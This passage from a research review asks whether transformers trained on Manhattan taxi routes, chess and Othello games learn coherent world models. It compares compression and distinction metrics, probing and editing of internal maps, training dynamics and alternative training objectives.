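- **Sequence distinction** uses two histories that end in different states. Recall is the share of the shortest truly distinguishing continuations that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that really are legal after the first history only.

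The guessing model passes every compression test because it treats all histories alike, but its distinction recall is zero. A model that treated every history as unique would have the opposite problem, so a coherent model has to do well on both measures.

### Taxi rides in Manhattan

The Manhattan map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, with each direction of travel counted separately. Each training sequence lists a ride's origin, destination and turns, in that order. Vafa and colleagues generated the rides in three ways: as shortest routes, as routes that would be shortest with random traffic delays, and as random walks through the streets.

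| | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rides | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Most likely next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid rides without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid rides with frequent detours | 0% | 0% | 51% |

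For the last row, the researchers replaced three in four turns with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. The shortest-route model broke down at much lower replacement rates. It found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections, but only 66% of its rides were valid when the researchers replaced one turn in a hundred, and only 6% were valid when they replaced one in ten.

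They also reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 rides from the random-route model. Their algorithm used real streets wherever a ride followed them, and added a false street only where the ride took an impossible turn. The resulting map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they inserted random mistakes into correct rides at the same rate, and the map reconstructed from those rides was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's mistakes were not just occasional slips in following a correct map.

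The compression score of 0.50 depends on the 1% threshold. In a smaller set of tests, the random-route model's compression score was 0.16 with a 10% threshold and 0.79 with a 0.01% threshold, and its distinction scores were still almost perfect at 0.01%. With a 0.0001% threshold, compression reached 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11. No threshold tested gave perfect scores on every measure, so the incoherence is real, but a score of 0.50 does not mean that half the map is missing.

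### A faithful map behind the wrong turns

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked for the map inside the same random-route model. They averaged the model's internal state over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave each intersection a direction in the model's internal space. On new rides, the nearest average identified the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

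Being able to read a position from the model's internal state does not prove that the model uses it, so the researchers edited that position. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. After the taxi had reached the first intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the internal state and added the second's. In 93% of 200 such scenes, the model then chose the right move for the second intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time after an edit with a random intersection.

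The model also represents the streets. Simple classifiers could predict from its state during a ride which intersection each legal move would lead to. They were 89% accurate at intersections they had not been fitted on. The model also has a "goal compass", a circular representation of the direction to the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed it, over 99% of moves remained legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%.

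One explanation for the wrong turns is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Most of the variation among 4,516 intersection directions lies in 244 dimensions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.65, a position signal of strength 400 along the true direction also registers as 260 along the wrong one, so the true direction leads by 140. If the signal weakens to 200, the lead shrinks to 70, and moderate noise can make the wrong intersection more active than the true one. The model then favours turns that are legal at the wrong intersection.

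Most of these mistakes are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so a turn that is legal at the mistaken intersection is usually legal at the true one. The harmful ones occur mainly in long rides that are still far from their destination, where the position signal is weakest. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 moves from the goal make up 0.1% of states in ordinary rides. In rides like those used to reconstruct the map, they make up 5.4% of states but 57% of illegal moves.

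Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, with both routes in each pair ending at the same intersection. The model located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. They then kept the routes fixed and moved only the destination. Compression fell from 0.98 when the destination was up to four moves away to 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away. A low score can therefore result from errors after the shared intersection, even if the model represents both routes as ending at the same place.

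As a final check, they added the correct intersection's direction after every move.

| Random-route model | Unaltered | With position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that reach the goal | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The edit removed about two-thirds of the failures on ordinary test rides, but only about a third of those in compression and a quarter of those with detours. Either a single edit at one layer is too crude to repair the position signal fully, or interference explains only some of the failures.

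The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because a network's implicit world model can be coherent internally even when its outputs are not. Vafa and colleagues showed that the random-route model's outputs do not fit any plausible map, and anyone who relied on it for directions would still get impossible ones. Beckmann and colleagues showed that the same model's internal map is accurate and that it uses that map. The earlier control does not rule this out, because it inserted mistakes at random, whereas interference produces them mainly on long, unfamiliar rides and favours particular wrong intersections.

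The reply does not extend to the other two models. The same method located the taxi reliably at only 13% of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17% in the noisy one. Classifiers predicted where a street led with 24% and 12% accuracy, respectively. Both models had a working goal compass, which Beckmann and colleagues could steer almost as precisely as the random-route model's. These models seem to head in roughly the right direction with only a poor map, a heuristic that works on direct routes and fails after a detour. They may hold more information about position than the averaging method detects. In a separate test on the shortest-route model, a trained classifier read the position correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the averaging method. But edits along the classifier's directions changed the model's moves less often, so the extra information may have little effect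 on its choices.

### How the map develops during training

To see when these abilities appear, Beckmann and colleagues trained a narrower model on the random routes for 300,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. The results come from a single run.

| Training step | Intersections located reliably | Full set of legal turns correct | Error in goal direction | Rides without an illegal move | Compression |
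|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 78° | 1.8% | 0.40 |
| 1,500 | 9% | 87% | 25° | 3.3% | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 71% | 99% | 19° | 49% | 0.08 |
| 45,000 | 98% | 99% | 19° | 87% | 0.33 |
| 300,000 | 99.6% | 99% | 18° | 95% | 0.48 |

(The third column is the share of intersections whose averaged internal state gives exactly the right set of legal turns.)

The model learned legal turns and the goal direction before exact location. At step 3,000, the averaged states correctly gave the legal turns for 98% of intersections, but the model could reliably locate the taxi at only 22%. It first grouped intersections by their legal turns, which is enough to predict the next turn, and later learned to tell apart the intersections within each group. The grouping is a heuristic in the sense used here, because it works at intersections of the same type but fails when the model has to predict where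 a turn leads.

At step 200 the model could not yet navigate, and its compression score of 0.40 came from predictions that were wrong in the same way after two different routes, not from a coherent map. A researcher who looked only at compression would have concluded that coherence collapsed between steps 200 and 1,500, just as the model was learning which turns are legal. The measure is informative only for models that already perform reasonably well.

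This history differs from grokking in several ways. The abilities improved gradually over the saved checkpoints, with no sign of a memorizing phase or a long delay. The early solution also partly survived. At the end of training, 89% of intersection directions were still closest to the average of their own legal-turn group, down from a peak of 98%. The number of dimensions that held most of the variation among intersections grew from five at step 200 to 204 at the end, whereas the embedding in modular arithmetic uses fewer dimensions after the change to a general solution.

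The run offers some support for the transience claim, since a coarse rule developed into an accurate map through further training alone. Contrary to premise 5, however, training refined the heuristic into part of the map rather than replacing it. If this is typical, researchers looking for a sudden jump or a rival circuit could miss the improvement.

The compression score was still rising when training stopped. It rose by 0.155 between 45,000 and 300,000 steps, an almost sevenfold increase in training. Two points can't establish a trend, but if each further sevenfold increase added the same amount, a perfect score would take several hundred times as much training.

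### Better routes and a different objective

Route data made the largest difference to coherence. The random-route model had the most rides, but the amount of training does not explain its advantage. The noisy-route model was the same size and was trained on 8.4 billion tokens over five passes through its data, compared with 4.7 billion for the random-route model. Yet it scored 0.05 on compression, while the random-route model scored 0.50.

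The likely reason is that the two kinds of route require a model to predict different things. On shortest routes, a taxi bound for a given destination normally leaves an intersection by one particular street, and the direction of the destination is often enough to guess which one. On random routes, the taxi may take any street, so a model can predict well only by working out which turns are legal, which depends on the taxi's exact location. As in the controlled tasks, the training data determined which solution helped the model predict well.

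However, the shortest-route models may score poorly partly because they were trained only on efficient routes. Such a model should give very little probability to a legal turn that leads away from the goal, and the tests count this as rejecting the turn. Beckmann and colleagues also found that the models' internal maps were weak, which suggests that this is not the main problem.

Changing the training objective helped less. In Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, the model has to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Let hₜ be the state of the transformer's last layer after t tokens. A small additional network g receives only hₜ and the next token, and computes

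ĥₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁).

Training penalizes differences between the predicted state ĥₜ₊₁ and the state hₜ₊₁ that the transformer actually reaches, and between the token predictions that the two states lead to. A transformer can normally look back at every earlier token, so it does not have to summarize the history at each step. The small network cannot look back, so hₜ has to contain whatever is needed to continue. After training, the transformer works without the small network.

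Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, hₜ is a belief state, meaning it holds everything in the history that helps predict the future. The theorem does not guarantee compression, because a state that recorded the complete history would also be a belief state, yet it would differ for every route to the same intersection. Any tendency to merge such routes must come from the practical advantage of states that a small network can easily predict.

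On the random taxi routes, models trained this way did better on several measures than ordinary models of the same size.

| Six passes through the random routes | Next token only | Next token and next state |
|---|---|---|
| Compression (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Compression (Beckmann and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Valid rides with random detours | 85% | 95% |
| Effective rank of the internal states | 160 | 53 |
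| Accuracy in reading where streets lead | 82% | 95% |

The new objective's gain in compression score is modest and its size uncertain, because the two teams' scores for the same released models differ by more than that gain. The improvement in the street test is clearer. It is also consistent with the objective, because the next internal state depends on which intersection a turn leads to. Predicting further ahead does not always help, since a model that used joint multi-token prediction, another way to predict several future tokens, had a compression score of only 0.32.

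### Evidence from chess and Othello

Chess has far more states than a taxi map, so researchers cannot check all of them. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for failures instead. They trained 24 transformers on six collections of games, three of random legal moves and three of skilled play, using four training objectives. An adversary then played White against each model, always choosing the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

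A sound model would never respond with an illegal move or wrongly predict that the game was over. None of the 24 models was sound. The model trained in the ordinary way on 10 million random games made legal moves 99.86% of the time in new games, but the adversary made it fail in 97% of games. It made an illegal move in 45% of games, and in the remaining failures it wrongly predicted that the game was over.

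Models trained on larger datasets did better. The adversary forced an illegal move in 84% of games against models trained on half a million random games, compared with 70% for 2 million and 45% for 10 million. But every model made three passes through its data, so twenty times as many games also meant twenty times as many training steps. The experiment cannot separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

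The models trained on skilled play seemed more robust at first. The adversary succeeded less than 40% of the time against the model trained in the ordinary way on 16 million human games when play began from openings in the training data. Its success rate was 86% when play began with 60 random moves. Like the taxi model, this model was much less reliable in situations that its training data rarely covered.

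Many models' performance also depended on the length of the game. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and some models played well up to that point and then suddenly became unreliable. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that these models have no representation of the board that is independent of game length. For at least one of them, the types of failure suggest a less serious problem. The model trained on 10 million random games to predict all legal moves at once failed in 87% of games against an opponent that moved at random, but it made an illegal move in only 6%. Most of its failures were wrong predictions that the game had ended, which is unsurprising in a model that never trained on a game longer than 150 moves.

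The chess study also trained some models to report the position of every piece. With the larger datasets, these reports became almost perfectly accurate, but the models were hardly any sounder. The parts of the internal state that affected the reports were nearly independent of those that affected the next move. This is why the editing experiments on the taxi model matter more than how accurately one can read its position. However, the chess study read the board only from the last layer, so the models may have used a representation of the board in earlier layers.

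Othello provides the best example of a coherent model. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing networks, one trained on championship games and the other on randomly generated games.

| | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Valid games with one move in ten replaced at random | 5% | 97% |

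A transformer can therefore become almost fully coherent by these measures through ordinary next-token training. The LessWrong report attributed such a network's tracking of the board to a bag of heuristics. If that is right, a large enough collection of heuristics can produce a coherent world model, and a model can become coherent without replacing its heuristics.

The two networks may differ as much because of the number of games they were trained on as because of randomness, since the championship collection has only about 140,000 games and the random one has millions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on different amounts of both. For models not pretrained on text, the share of illegal moves was 14 to 21% after training on 200,000 random games, below 0.1% after training on all the random games, and about 4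 to 6% after training on the full championship collection. Random games were therefore no better than championship games at a similar dataset size, although each model was tested on the kind of game it was trained on, and skilled play is more predictable.

Even the best models in that study did worse when they had to produce two moves in a row. Their two-move error rates were 3 to 6% after training on all the random games and 22 to 37% after training on all the championship games. The taxi models show the same weakness on longer continuations.

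Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained small transformers for much longer, with 250 passes through data from Othello and several variants with different rules. The finished networks predicted the distribution of legal moves almost perfectly. A simple classifier could read the board from their internal states, and editing the board representation in those states changed the moves they predicted. This shows that a network can have a usable board representation after very long training, but we would need to compare the same networks at earlier stages to tell whether the length of training produced it.

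### Longer training and weight decay

A literature search found no study that varies weight decay and measures its effect on compression or distinction. It also found no run in which researchers trained a navigation model far past overfitting to see whether its map became coherent.

The original taxi experiments could not have revealed such a change. Vafa and colleagues trained the shortest-route model until it overfitted and then kept the checkpoint with the best validation results, which would have missed a late improvement like the one in the division experiment. They trained the random-route model for only one pass through its data. In the chess study, every model was trained for three passes with a weight decay of 0.01.

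The closest test of longer training, *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026), uses much simpler worlds. A typical world has 1,024 states and two actions, L and R, that undo each other. The researchers withheld a tenth of one action's transitions from training, all of which followed from the transitions that remained. For example, if L leads from state 2 to state 1, R must lead from 1 back to 2, even if the training data never include that step.

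Researchers trained transformers on two-step paths in two ways. In next-state training, the input includes the state in the middle of the path. In compositional training, the input leaves that state out, so the network has to combine the two actions itself.

With next-state training, the networks fitted all the transitions in their training data but remained at chance on the withheld ones, whether training lasted 15,000 steps or 300,000. Larger networks and larger worlds did not help. In another world, where the order of two actions makes no difference, networks with this training still failed after 1.5 million steps. With compositional training, networks in the first world got at least 93% of the withheld transitions right. They had fitted the training data by step 1,200 but did not get half of the withheld transitions right until about step 16,000, a delay similar to grokking.

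A simple linear model shows why the objective matters. Suppose each state s has a list of numbers xₛ, each action a has a matrix Mₐ, and a matrix U reads the next state from U Mₐ xₛ. In next-state training, one can replace every Mₐ with G Mₐ and U with U G⁻¹, for any invertible matrix G, without changing a single prediction. The result of an action therefore does not need to have the same form as a state that the network receives as input. If the middle state is hidden, the prediction becomes

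U M_R M_L xₛ,

so M_L xₛ has to be a suitable input for M_R. The easiest way to achieve this is for M_L xₛ to equal the list for the state that L leads to. If that holds for enough states, M_R reverses M_L everywhere, including in the withheld transitions.

These results suggest that long training does not always produce a structured model. They support premise 2, because the same transitions led to a general solution only when the objective favoured one. They may also explain the taxi model's good map. A taxi sequence includes the origin and destination but none of the intersections between them, so the model has to combine turns much as in compositional training.

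In worlds where repeating one action several times returns to the starting state, networks given compositional training never learned to use that fact, even when trained for longer. Their accuracy also fell from 95% to 49% when a withheld transition depended on another withheld transition, although training on longer paths improved it considerably.

For the taxi models, the effect of longer training with weight decay probably depends on the training routes. With random routes, a more precise map predicts legal turns better, so the training loss already favours coherence. With shortest routes, a model that tracks only a rough position and a direction makes few errors, so weight decay would help only if an accurate map needed smaller weights than the model's existing solution. One could test this by continuing the shortest-route run past overfitting at several strengths of weight decay, and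 measuring at each checkpoint how many intersections the model can locate, along with its compression and distinction scores.
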